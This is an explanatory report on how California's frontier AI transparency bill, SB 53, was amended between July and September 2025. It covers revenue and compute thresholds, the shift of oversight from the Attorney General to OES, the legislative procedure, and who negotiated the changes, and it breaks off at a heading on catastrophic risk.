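# The September 2025 amendments to California's frontier AI bill, SB 53

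## What was SB 53, and what did it require in July 2025?

Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a 2025 California law that requires the companies building the largest AI models to publish information about how they handle the risk of a catastrophe and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and the Legislature amended it repeatedly before passing it in September 2025. The two most important versions for this report are the prints of 17 July 2025 (the "July text") and 5 September 2025 (the "final text"). The July text came out of the Assembly's privacy committee. The Assembly rewrote the bill on the floor to produce the final text, which became Chapter 138 of the Statutes of 2025.

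### The veto of SB 1047

Wiener had already proposed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), it would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. It would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen the system. A developer whose model caused deaths or serious damage could have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat offence.

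Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill singled out models by their cost and size rather than their actual risks. He argued that a small, specialised model might be as dangerous as a huge one, so a law aimed only at huge models could give the public "a false sense of security". It would also have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large system. Newsom wanted rules based on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading. He still agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

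### The working group's advice

That same month Newsom asked three academics and policy experts to work out a better-founded approach. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, published a draft report in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final version on 17 June.

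*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) offered principles and took no position on any particular bill. Under its motto, "trust but verify," policy would rely on what developers know about their own systems and give outsiders some means of checking it.

The group began its case for transparency with how little developers disclosed. It cited the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on their public disclosures. They averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for what they did to reduce those risks, and 15% for what happened once people were using the models. The group wanted more disclosure in all three areas, and also about how developers acquire training data, test models before release and secure model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). It was also interested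 in what happens inside the companies before any release, and pointed out that biosecurity rules already cover internal research whether or not anything leaves the laboratory.

A developer can disclose only what it knows, so Bommasani and colleagues also called for third-party assessment. Outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than any in-house team, and they have no commercial tie to the developer. The most concrete proposal for third-party assessment was a legal safe harbor for independent researchers, since companies' terms of service often forbid testing that exposes safety flaws. Some commenters on the draft replied that third-party evaluation was still immature and had no agreed standards, a concern that came up again when the Legislature considered audits.

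The group had noticed a gap in existing whistleblower law. Most protections cover people who report illegal acts, but an employee who watches a company release a model in breach of its own safety policy may have seen something dangerous that is not illegal. The group suggested that lawmakers might consider protecting good-faith reports of risk, and would have to decide whether to give contractors the same protection.

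Bommasani and colleagues modeled their proposed incident reporting system on those that American agencies already use to collect reports of aircraft incidents, car defects and reactions to vaccines. Developers would have to report incidents, and users could choose to. The list of reportable harms would start narrow, so that unimportant reports did not obscure important ones, and agencies would widen it as they learned. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that such a system needs staff to read the reports, and that compliance can be poor even where reporting is compulsory. They also thought the government could keep reports confidential if they contained proprietary information.

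The remaining recommendation relevant to SB 53 was that lawmakers should be able to change the thresholds that determine which companies a law covers. They should also be able to replace the metric a threshold is based on if it no longer makes sense.

### Why the law counts computing operations

The July text defined a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are examples. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models at any given time. Because that group keeps changing, a law about frontier AI needs a measurable stand-in for "most capable".

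SB 53 uses a threshold based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out in training a model. The July text set the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. The threshold is a total, although the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection at one point mistakenly described it as operations "per second". It would take 10,000 chips, each performing a quadrillion (10^15) operations per second, about 116 days of uninterrupted work to reach that total. President Biden's executive order on AI, since rescinded, used the same figure. The European Union's AI Act uses one ten times lower, 10^25, to identify models that it presumes to pose systemic risk.

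Compute is attractive mostly for practical reasons. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and so knows early whether the law will apply. A developer can test for dangerous capabilities only once it has a model, and can count users only after release, which is too late for any duty that concerns how the developer trains the model. Methods for counting operations are also fairly settled, and the operators of large computing facilities may be able to check a developer's figure independently.

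Training compute is a poor measure of danger, for several reasons that Bommasani and colleagues describe. Text and image models use very different amounts of it. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. Training compute also doesn't reflect how widely people use a model or for what, and it leaves out the computing done when a model answers a question, which makes up a growing share in newer systems. The group concluded that a compute threshold should not stand alone and works best as an easy first filter for finding developers who deserve a closer look.

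This was awkward for SB 53, because Newsom had based his veto of SB 1047 on much the same objection. The July text kept the compute threshold anyway, but added a $100 million annual revenue test and let the Attorney General update the definition by regulation, by January 2027 and every year after that. In their July letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and allied trade groups quoted both the veto message and the "initial filter" passage against the bill. They had a point about the threshold, but crossing it had much milder consequences than under SB 1047, which would have kept some models off the market. SB 53 mainly required developers to explain their practices, and that difference probably helped its prospects more than any refinement of the threshold.

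### The text of 17 July

When the Senate passed SB 53, 37 to 0, the bill dealt largely with whistleblowers and a public computing project, CalCompute. Wiener added the disclosure and incident-reporting duties on 8 July, three weeks after the working group published its final report. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, written that week, suggested the report may have given him the go-ahead.

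The privacy committee then strengthened the bill further at its hearing on 16 July, with Wiener's agreement. Among other things, the committee's amendments:

- made developers state the thresholds at which they would treat a model as dangerous, and disclose when a model reached one
- made them disclose whether they could promptly shut down the copies of a model under their control (SB 1047 would have required them to have that ability)
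- added a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that put lives in imminent danger
- added independent audits, and filled in the penalties, which earlier drafts had left blank.

The revenue test was added at the same hearing and had the opposite effect, since it spared smaller companies. The committee passed the amended bill by 9 votes to 0, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) and the legislative history on FastDemocracy, a bill-tracking site. However, the committee's own analysis from September lists the vote as 10 to 0. The amended text appeared in print the day after the hearing.

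The bill set no safety standard of its own. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee, told the hearing that developers would define their own protocols, make them public and "then they will have to follow them", Bloomberg Law reported. A developer could in principle comply by publishing a weak plan and following it, though outsiders could then see how weak it was. The bill's effect therefore depended heavily on how much developers had to publish and whether anyone could check it.

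The July text placed its main duties on "large developers", meaning developers that had passed both the compute threshold and the revenue test.

- A safety and security protocol. The developer had to write, publish and carry out a plan for managing catastrophic risk, roughly the risk that a model helps bring about an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.
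- A transparency report, due by the time the developer released a new or substantially modified model, with the results of its risk assessments and its reasons for going ahead.
- Published assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, meaning the developer's use of its models inside the company.
- Reports of critical safety incidents to the Attorney General, normally within 15 days. Members of the public could send in reports too.
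- A yearly audit by an independent third party, starting in 2030.
- Protection for whistleblowers against retaliation, including contractors who worked on catastrophic risk.
- Civil penalties in tiers. The lowest went up to $10,000, for unknowing violations that endangered nobody, and the highest up to $10 million, for repeated knowing violations that created a material risk of death, serious injury or catastrophe.
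- A plan for CalCompute.

Much of this follows the June report closely. The working group designed the mix of mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from the public, and the whistleblower clause covered evidence of catastrophic risk even when no one had broken a law. The July text left out other parts of the advice. It had no safe harbor for outside researchers, and it did not require developers to disclose where training data came from or how people used a model after release. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's three sponsors, told the committee that SB 53 implemented the report's principles, while the Chamber of Commerce coalition said the bill diverged from them. The sponsors had the stronger case on disclosure, incidents and whistleblowers.

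### CalCompute

SB 53 proposed CalCompute, a publicly owned cloud computing cluster with its own staff, to be set up inside the University of California if possible. Wiener had carried the proposal over from SB 1047. Unlike the rest of the bill, it put no duty on AI companies. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that academic researchers cannot afford computing power on anything like the scale of large developers, which makes it hard for them to study the most advanced systems.

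The bill did not build the cluster but set up a 14-member consortium within the state's Government Operations Agency to plan it. Four members would come from universities, research institutions and national laboratories, three from labour organisations and three from public-interest groups, and the other four would be technology experts. They would work out what CalCompute would cost, who would run it and who could use it. The agency had to send their report to the Legislature by 1 January 2027, at which point the consortium would dissolve. The section would take effect only if the Legislature appropriated funds for it.

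The September amendments left the plan for CalCompute essentially unchanged. For a second hearing on 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the ways the floor amendments had narrowed the bill, and its list did not include CalCompute. One of the bill's co-sponsors spoke about the project at that hearing, according to CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025).

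## How was the text rewritten between July and the September votes?

The Assembly rewrote SB 53 twice in a week. The Appropriations Committee released the bill with amendments on 29 August, and these appeared in a print dated 2 September. On 5 September, the Assembly replaced much of that text on the floor. The second rewrite was much larger, but the official summaries compare the finished bill with the July text and so do not separate the two rounds.

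### The suspense file

In July, SB 53 went from the privacy committee to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which considers what bills would cost the state. According to the committee's analysis of the July text, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Department of Justice expected to need eight new staff and about $2 million a year to handle incident reports and enforce the law. The department, which the Attorney General runs, told the committee it could not do this without extra money. The Government Operations Agency estimated that planning CalCompute would cost another $2.5 million, but could not provide a breakdown.

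The committee placed SB 53 on its suspense file on 20 August. The file holds bills with significant costs until late in the session, when the committee can see their combined cost and decides on them all together.

The committee makes these decisions in private, according to the San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet. The chair then reads out the results at a public hearing. On 29 August the chair, Buffy Wicks, went through a list of 261 bills alphabetically by author, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Appropriations* (2025). Some passed unchanged, and others passed with amendments that Wicks described in a phrase or two. The committee held back other bills, which usually kills them, or made them "two-year bills" that had to wait until 2026. Nobody debated the individual bills. Wicks said the state's poor finances had forced the committee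 to make tough choices.

The committee passed SB 53 "as amended" by 11 votes to 1, with three members not voting. Two days before the hearing, Bloomberg Government's *California Lawmakers Hope AI Bill Can Pass Muster With Newsom* (2025) reported that Wiener was negotiating with the bill's opponents in the tech industry and trying to persuade Newsom to sign it.

### The print of 2 September

The best guide to the 2 September version of the bill is Assembly staff's floor analysis, the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). Staff prepare these summaries for members before third reading, the stage at which the full house debates a bill and votes on it. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) dates the analysis to 3 September.

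The clearest change was to the revenue test. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described an amendment adding "an annual revenue threshold of $100 million" to the definition of a large developer. The September analysis repeats the sentence with $500 million instead. Somebody must have changed the figure deliberately, so the increase almost certainly came from the Appropriations Committee. This fits Bloomberg Government's *Sacramento's To-Do List Before Sept. 12* (2025), which reported on 2 September that the committee had "narrowed" the bill.

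The committee probably raised the threshold to settle an argument about policy, not to save money. The state would need much the same reporting system and many of the same staff whether it oversaw five companies or ten, and the floor analysis repeated the August cost estimates unchanged.

This first round of amendments seems to have kept most of the July structure. Large developers still had to write a safety and security protocol and disclose whether they could shut a model down. The Attorney General still received incident reports and could redefine "large developer" by regulation from 2027. The whistleblower protections still covered contractors. The analysis doesn't list audits among the bill's requirements, so the audit clause may already have been removed.

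These points are less certain than the revenue figure, because the staff had clearly reused old material. Their summary includes a duty from SB 1047 that required operators of computing clusters to collect information about customers. It also calls the civil penalty "unspecified", although the July text had filled in the amounts. A sentence that staff altered is still good evidence that the bill changed. They may have forgotten to update others, so unchanged wording is weaker evidence that the bill stayed the same.

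### The floor rewrite of 5 September

By 3 September the bill had reached third reading and was waiting for a final vote. The Assembly amended it again on Friday, 5 September, after suspending Rule 69(b)(1), one of its rules on floor amendments. That was the deadline for floor amendments under Joint Rule 61, which sets the legislative calendar. Floor managers, the members who present bills from the other house, had until 5 p.m. to submit them, according to CalMatters' transcript of a floor session that week. SB 53's floor manager was Bauer-Kahan, the chair of the privacy committee.

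Staff then wrote the California Legislature's second *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a floor analysis dated 8 September. The table below compares it with the first analysis to show what the floor rewrite changed. The column for 2 September relies on the first analysis and has the same uncertainties.

| Provision | July text | 2 September print | Final text (5 September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million | $500 million |
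| Transparency duty on frontier developers below that threshold | None | None | A basic transparency report |
| Name of the developer's safety plan | Safety and security protocol | Safety and security protocol | Frontier AI framework |
| Recipient of incident reports | Attorney General | Attorney General | OES |
| Power to adjust which developers the law covers | Attorney General, by regulation | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |
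| Disclosure of whether the developer can shut a model down | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whistleblower protection for contractors | Yes | Yes | No |

Small edits in the second analysis support this reading. The first analysis described protections for "employees and contractors of large developers", while the second refers to "employees of frontier model developers". Staff kept contractors in the description after the Appropriations amendments and removed them only after the floor rewrite, which suggests that the bill changed at the same point. They also dropped the shutdown disclosure from their list of the bill's features, and it does not appear in the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws and policies. Staff also changed their overall assessment of the bill from "light-touch" to "extremely light-touch".

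The fullest official list of changes is in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the analysis for its September hearing. The committee described the 13 entries as ways the bill had narrowed since the committee last passed it, in July. The California Legislature's last *Senate Third Reading* (2025) before the Assembly vote, headed "As Amended September 5", reproduced the list under "Recent amendments". A member could easily have concluded that all 13 changes were made that day, but the increase in the revenue threshold was made earlier.

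Some of the other entries must date from the floor rewrite. For example, the final text has developers send OES confidential summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use, and OES had no role in the bill before 5 September. The San Francisco Public Press reports that the bill was also changed that day to require reports of stolen or altered model weights only in cases involving death or injury. That is plausible, but the outlet's chronology is not fully reliable. It put the bill's casualty threshold at 100 people until 5 September, but the figure was already 50 in the July text and the 3 September analysis.

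The two floor analyses don't establish when three other changes on the list were made: the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, the exemption for misleading statements made in good faith, and the ban on local regulation of frontier models. All three were in the bill by the evening of 5 September.

### The 72-hour rule and the second hearing

On 8 September the Assembly sent SB 53 back to the privacy committee under Assembly Rule 77.2. Bauer-Kahan said at the hearing that the rule applied because the Assembly had substantially amended the bill on the floor after the committee heard it in July. The procedure lets the members who know a subject best review a bill that has changed since they approved it. To fit the hearing in, the Assembly suspended Joint Rule 62(a), which normally requires several days' public notice.

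By this point the house rules mattered less than the California constitution, which forbids the Legislature to pass a bill until its final text has been in print and online for at least 72 hours. Voters added this requirement in 2016 by approving Proposition 54, in response to a familiar end-of-session tactic. Leaders would replace a bill's contents and hold the vote a few hours later, before most members or the public could read it. The Legislature can suspend its own rules, as it did several times for SB 53, but not this requirement. Only the governor can shorten the wait, by stating in writing that a state of emergency makes it necessary.

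Even a small amendment restarts the 72 hours. The Legislature was due to adjourn on 12 September, so 9 September was the last practical day to put a new text into print. The rewrite of 5 September was in time, but the privacy committee did not meet until 11 September. An amendment made that day could not have come to a vote before 14 September, the day after the Senate's final vote on the bill. The committee could therefore approve or stop the bill, but could not realistically change it.

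At the hearing, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, a trade group for large technology companies, still formally opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it. They could no longer expect to get an amendment that year. The committee's staff noted that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions since the new text appeared "late last week".

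The hearing was short. Bauer-Kahan allowed each side two witnesses, with two minutes each. Wiener listed the main changes, including the end of the Attorney General's power to issue regulations and the new confidential reports to OES. Ronak Daylami of the Chamber of Commerce thanked him for his work and referred members to the group's letter for its remaining concerns. Diane Dixon, the committee's Republican vice chair, asked why the large platforms had not taken a position. Wiener said he couldn't speak for them. The committee passed the bill by 12 votes to 1, whereas in July nobody on the committee had voted against it.

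### The final votes

The next day, the Assembly suspended its Rule 63, held both the second and third readings, and passed the bill, with Dixon voting in favor. The official tally was 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a copy of the legislative record.

The San Francisco Public Press reported the Assembly vote as 57 to 7. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Unfinished Business* (2025), a briefing for senators time-stamped 10.23 that night, gives 45 to 7 and notes that the roll call was not yet available. All three counts have the same number of noes, so some members probably added their yes votes after the first count. The Assembly allows this as long as it doesn't change the result.

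Because the Assembly had amended a Senate bill, the Senate had to approve the changes, a step called concurrence. The full Senate had last voted on the bill in May, before Wiener added the disclosure and incident-reporting duties, so the concurrence vote was its first on the main part of the law. Senators could accept or reject the Assembly's text but not amend it. They accepted it on 13 September by 29 votes to 8.

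The senators' briefing was partly out of date. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses correctly said that OES would receive incident reports, but it also included an old statement from Wiener's office saying that the Attorney General would receive them and could adjust the scope of the law. The briefing also repeated the August cost estimate, which covered a reporting system at the Department of Justice that the bill no longer created.

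The Legislature sent the bill to Newsom on 23 September. He signed it on the 29th, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### Who negotiated the changes?

Three people on the bill's side said the governor's administration took part in the talks over the amendments. Wiener told the September hearing that after July he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" and then taken amendments on the floor, according to CalMatters' transcript. Adam Billen of Encode, a youth-led advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, testified that the final round of amendments came from negotiations with the administration and stakeholders. Erik Mebust, Wiener's communications director, told the San Francisco Public Press that the discussions involved the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics.

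All three wanted the bill to become law, and it helped their case to say that the governor had already helped shape it. But Wiener and Billen made their statements publicly while the bill was on its way to Newsom's desk, when a false claim about his staff would have been foolish. The evidence that the administration was involved is about as strong as it could be without documents from the talks.

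Billen came closest to saying what the administration had asked for. He said that the last round addressed "good faith concerns about large developers", added transparency requirements for small ones and brought the bill closer to the working group's recommendations. So the talks produced at least one new duty along with the concessions. But Billen did not say which party had proposed which change, and neither he nor Wiener told the hearing that Newsom had made his signature conditional on any of them. Newsom had already vetoed an earlier bill of Wiener's, so Wiener would have had good reason to accommodate him even without an explicit threat.

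Probably the best circumstantial evidence that the governor's staff influenced particular clauses is the shift of responsibilities from the Attorney General, whom Californians elect separately from the governor, to agencies under the governor. Before 5 September, the Attorney General was to collect incident reports and decide by regulation which developers the law covered. The final text gave the reports to OES, which is part of the governor's office, and an advisory role on coverage to the Department of Technology, which belongs to an agency under the governor. Both changes came in the round that Billen connected with the administration, and it would be natural for the governor's staff to prefer agencies that answer to him.

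It is not conclusive. Companies had their own reason to want only the Legislature to be able to widen the law, since a new statute is harder to pass than a regulation. Cost does not seem to explain the move. The last Assembly floor analysis estimated that OES might need low millions of dollars a year, and the Department of Technology possibly hundreds of thousands more. That is at least roughly what the Department of Justice had expected to spend.

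The evidence that industry influenced the bill is more direct. The privacy committee's staff wrote that the Legislature had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", and the organised opponents were mostly business and technology groups. Mebust named two industry participants. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, provided what the Public Press called "technical assistance", and Wiener held discussions with TechNet.

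"Technical assistance" could mean anything from checking a definition to drafting a clause, and Mebust's account does not link Anthropic to any particular edit. Anthropic's lobbyist spoke in favour of the bill at the September hearing, and the company's letter to the Legislature commended Wiener and Newsom for their leadership. The letter also describes the confidential summaries of internal-use assessments, so Anthropic was endorsing the rewritten bill, not the July text. The praise for Newsom is consistent with his staff having helped shape the bill, but it could equally refer to the working group he had set up, which the letter also mentions.

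TechNet got talks but still opposed the bill. In a joint letter, TechNet, the Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association said they appreciated the "meaningful improvements" in the recent amendments and asked for several more. Wiener had made concessions without ending the groups' opposition, though their tone was friendlier. He may have thought that a narrower bill would be easier for Newsom to sign whatever TechNet did. If so, the governor's views were important even for changes that began as industry complaints.

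Nobody has publicly explained the individual edits. The San Francisco Public Press asked Wiener's staff why the amendments were necessary and who worked on particular lines. A spokesperson replied by email, "Unfortunately we are unable to answer these questions." In an interview on 17 September, four days after the Senate vote, Wiener said he could not remember many of the details after the end-of-session rush. The trade groups' letters show what they requested in writing, but a clause that matches a letter may have reached the bill through the governor's office, or from someone else in the talks who wanted the same thing.

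## Which developers, models and harms does the final bill cover?

A handful of definitions in SB 53 determine which companies have duties, which of their models those duties concern, and how serious a possible harm must be to count. The September amendments rewrote nearly all of these definitions. Most of the changes narrowed the bill, but two widened it. A company must now count its affiliates' revenue along with its own, and developers with little revenue have some duties for the first time.

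### Developers

The July text regulated only one category of company, the "large developer", which had to meet both the compute threshold and the $100 million revenue test. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its July analysis that Anthropic had recently used the $100 million figure in a proposal for transparency rules, so the figure may well have come from a company the bill would regulate.

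*Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the final text that became law, defines two categories of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or begun to train, a model above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year.

An affiliate is anyone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same controlling owner. The final text counts affiliates' revenue along with the developer's, whereas the July text counted only the revenue of the "person" that trained the model. Suppose a group of companies with $10 billion in revenue keeps its AI laboratory in a subsidiary that earns $50 million. Read literally, the July text left the subsidiary out, but the final text makes it a large frontier developer. An investor without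 control is not an affiliate, however much it has invested. The act does not define control.

A developer can also have large resources without much revenue. A new laboratory that has raised billions of dollars from investors but sells nothing belongs in the lower tier, whatever models it trains. A fast-growing company moves to the upper tier only in the calendar year after its revenue passes $500 million.

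The 2 September version of the bill had the $500 million threshold but no lower tier, so it would have placed no requirements on a developer with $300 million in revenue. The 5 September version added the lower tier, perhaps partly to make up for the higher threshold.

Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a frontier model, report critical safety incidents, avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and comply with the whistleblower rules. Only large frontier developers must also write and follow a frontier AI framework, publish summaries of their risk assessments and send OES summaries about internal use.

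The act's civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers, which further weakens the lower tier. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law, but the Attorney General could not seek that penalty. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis that all frontier developers would remain subject to baseline requirements, but it did not mention that most of these requirements carried no penalty for smaller developers.

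### Models

Under the July text, one very large model was enough to make a company a large developer, but its duties also covered its other foundation models. It could leave a model out of its safety and security protocol only if the model was incapable of posing a material catastrophic risk, and it had to explain the exclusion. The privacy committee had tightened this clause in July. The previous version, dated 8 July, let a developer exclude models that "do not pose" such risks, which is easier to argue than incapability. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies had objected even to the looser version because it made developers justify each exclusion.

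The final text limits the main duties to frontier models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer no longer has to mention its smaller models or explain why it considers them safe.

Smaller models still appear in two places. The act encourages developers to report incidents involving foundation models below the threshold, but doesn't require them to. The Labor Code's whistleblower chapter also still defines catastrophic risk in terms of any foundation model, so a covered employee of a frontier developer can report a danger from a model that the company has no duty to write about. That definition could be left over from July or deliberate. The chapter's title also refers to foundation models, which makes an oversight a little less likely.

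The method of counting operations hardly changed, so later training still adds to the total. If a company uses 7×10^25 operations for a model's first training run and another 4×10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1×10^26, which makes it a frontier model.

The computing threshold is harder to apply when one company modifies another's model. Someone who downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it has a model that took more than 10^26 operations in total. The final text probably doesn't make that person a frontier developer, because the definition requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing to reach the threshold. The July text had no such wording. The act is less clear about the original developer's obligations for the modified model. In September the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked the Legislature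 to state that a developer has no obligations for models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified, but the final text contains no such statement.

### Three invented companies

Three hypothetical developers illustrate the combined effect. They have annual revenues of $50 million, $300 million and $2 billion, and none has affiliates. Each has trained one model with 2×10^26 operations and another with 5×10^25, and is about to release both.

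In the table, "full duties" are those of a large developer or large frontier developer, and "basic duties" are those of the lower tier.

| Annual revenue | July text: 2×10^26 model | July text: 5×10^25 model | Final text: 2×10^26 model | Final text: 5×10^25 model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | None | None | Basic duties | No duty to disclose or report |
| $300 million | Full duties | Full duties, unless the developer justifies excluding the model | Basic duties | No duty to disclose or report |
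| $2 billion | Full duties | Full duties, unless the developer justifies excluding the model | Full duties | No duty to disclose or report |

The $300 million company gains the most. It no longer has to write a safety plan or publish risk assessments for either model, and it is not subject to the act's civil penalty. The $50 million company is slightly worse off than in July, when it had no duties.

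The largest company still has the main duties, but only for its larger model. The smaller model is still substantial, since its 5×10^25 operations are five times the European Union's threshold. The change could also matter more over time. If the company learned to get the same abilities from half the computing, each new model would need only 10^26 operations and would fall just outside the definition, which requires more than 10^26. The July text would still have covered such models because the company had crossed the threshold once. Under the final text, the company would remain a large frontier developer, but its new models would not count as frontier models.

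If any of the three companies had trained only the smaller model, neither text would have covered that company. Both texts cover only companies with at least one model above the threshold, no matter how rich they are.

### The dispute over company size

Business groups objected to size thresholds in both versions. In their letter of 12 July, the Chamber of Commerce and its allies argued that the bill's coverage should depend on what a model can do, not on the size of its developer. They also warned Wiener against falling back on other measures of size, such as the amount spent on computing. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection accepted that compute was an imperfect measure. Four days after the letter, it chose the revenue test, another measure of size, as its remedy.

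(A separate group, the Chamber of Progress, attacked the bill's "$100,000,000 compute cost threshold". The 8 July print had no such threshold. SB 1047 did, and the group may have been working from an older text.)

The Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association repeated the objection in September, in a letter that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reproduced. They wrote that the bill covered models above 10^26 operations "but only if" the developer had at least $500 million in revenue. This was true of the main duties, but they overlooked the lower tier.

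The letter had better support from the governor's working group, which had cautioned against "customary developer-level metrics" in a passage the trade groups quoted. The working group reasoned that small organisations, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, can build influential and possibly dangerous models, and that thresholds based on a whole company's finances might catch huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

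The worry about other industries hardly applies to SB 53, because no company qualifies on revenue alone and a bank or a carmaker is unlikely to train a model with 10^26 operations as an experiment. The worry about small developers is more serious. Still, DeepSeek may be a better argument against the compute threshold than against the revenue threshold, because it became famous for getting strong results from relatively little computing. The final text doesn't cover a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, even if its developer earns billions.

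Wiener answered that the bill should not burden startups. In his statement in the July analysis, he stressed that it concerned only "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier of AI development". The committee gave the same reason for adding the revenue test. In the enacted findings, the Legislature repeated the aim of sparing smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged that they may pose a significant catastrophic risk in the future, when more legislation may be necessary. In its letter of support, Anthropic praised the exemptions for smaller companies, which it considered less likely to develop powerful models.

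However, statements by the bill's supporters also supplied an argument against the revenue test. Wiener's statement described the companies above the compute threshold as spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the compute threshold alone would not burden smaller companies. If they were right, no ordinary startup needed the revenue test's protection in 2025. The companies it spared would mostly have been laboratories with a lot of investors' money and few sales, which can afford to write a safety plan.

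The case for the revenue test is stronger in the long run. As computing gets cheaper, companies that really are small will be able to train models with 10^26 operations, and the revenue threshold will then protect them from the heavier duties. For now, it mostly gives young laboratories time before those duties begin.

The trade groups were right that revenue is a poor measure of danger, but Wiener was using it to identify who could bear the cost of compliance. The groups wanted "a risk-based framework for all frontier models", which would presumably have given startups the heavier duties too, even though the groups had warned in their July letter about stifling innovation in "lower-resourced environments". They also didn't propose a working test of risk. In July they suggested that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks for model capabilities, but those benchmarks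 still had to be developed.

The two tiers are a reasonable compromise in principle. A small developer with a dangerous frontier model must at least report a serious incident to the state, which the July text did not require. The main weakness is the lack of a penalty for small developers. This seems hard to justify by the needs of startups, since a court could have set a small penalty for a small company.

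### Who can change the thresholds?

Under the July text, the Attorney General's regulations would have defined "large developer" from 1 January 2027. The original definition would have remained in force until there were such regulations. They could have changed the figures in that definition or used a different measure, such as a model's capabilities.

Any new definition the Attorney General adopted had to apply to well-resourced developers at the frontier. If the Attorney General concluded that poorer or less advanced developers might create a substantial catastrophic risk, he could only send the Legislature a report with a proposal. The updates were also optional. The committee's analysis described them as a requirement, but the Chamber of Commerce's coalition pointed out that the text used the word "may".

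The coalition objected to the arrangement on more basic grounds, arguing that major policy decisions belonged to the Legislature and that the bill should not hand them to a body without expertise in the subject. It suggested that a yearly review by a legislative committee might work better, but did not endorse this.

The final text requires the Department of Technology to review recent evidence every year, starting on or before 1 January 2027, and advise on whether the act's definitions of a frontier model and of the two categories of developer need updating. The department then reports to the Legislature, which decides whether to change them. The committee expected that the department could recommend tests based on capabilities as well as new figures for compute or revenue.

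The California Legislature kept the five considerations that the July text had set out for the Attorney General:

- thresholds in federal law and international standards
- the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies
- whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply to it
- how simple the test is
- whether outsiders can verify the answer.

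It also added a requirement that the department's recommendations align with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that is consistent with the purposes of the act. If the federal government adopted a higher threshold, the department would have some reason to recommend the same one for California.

This is stronger than the July text in one respect, because the department must carry out a review every year, whereas the Attorney General could have chosen not to act. But the Legislature would have to pass a new statute to adopt any change the department recommends. If the department recommends a lower compute threshold in its first report, an ordinary bill passed in 2027 to adopt it would take effect in January 2028.

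The case for the change is that deciding whom a law covers is a political choice, and legislators answer to voters for it. But the Attorney General also answers to voters, and the department doesn't clearly have more expertise. It now mostly approves and oversees the state's own IT projects and keeps an inventory of the high-risk automated systems that state agencies use. It will have to learn about frontier AI from others, much as the Attorney General would have.

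The amendments also removed the July text's requirement that the Attorney General promptly warn the Legislature about dangerous developers outside the law's scope. The committee's list of changes did not mention this. The final text directs the Department of Technology to focus on frontier models and well-resourced developers. The department could still raise the subject of smaller developers, since it must assess evidence relevant to the act's purposes, but no official is now specifically required to tell the Legislature when they have become dangerous enough to regulate.

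### Catastrophic risk

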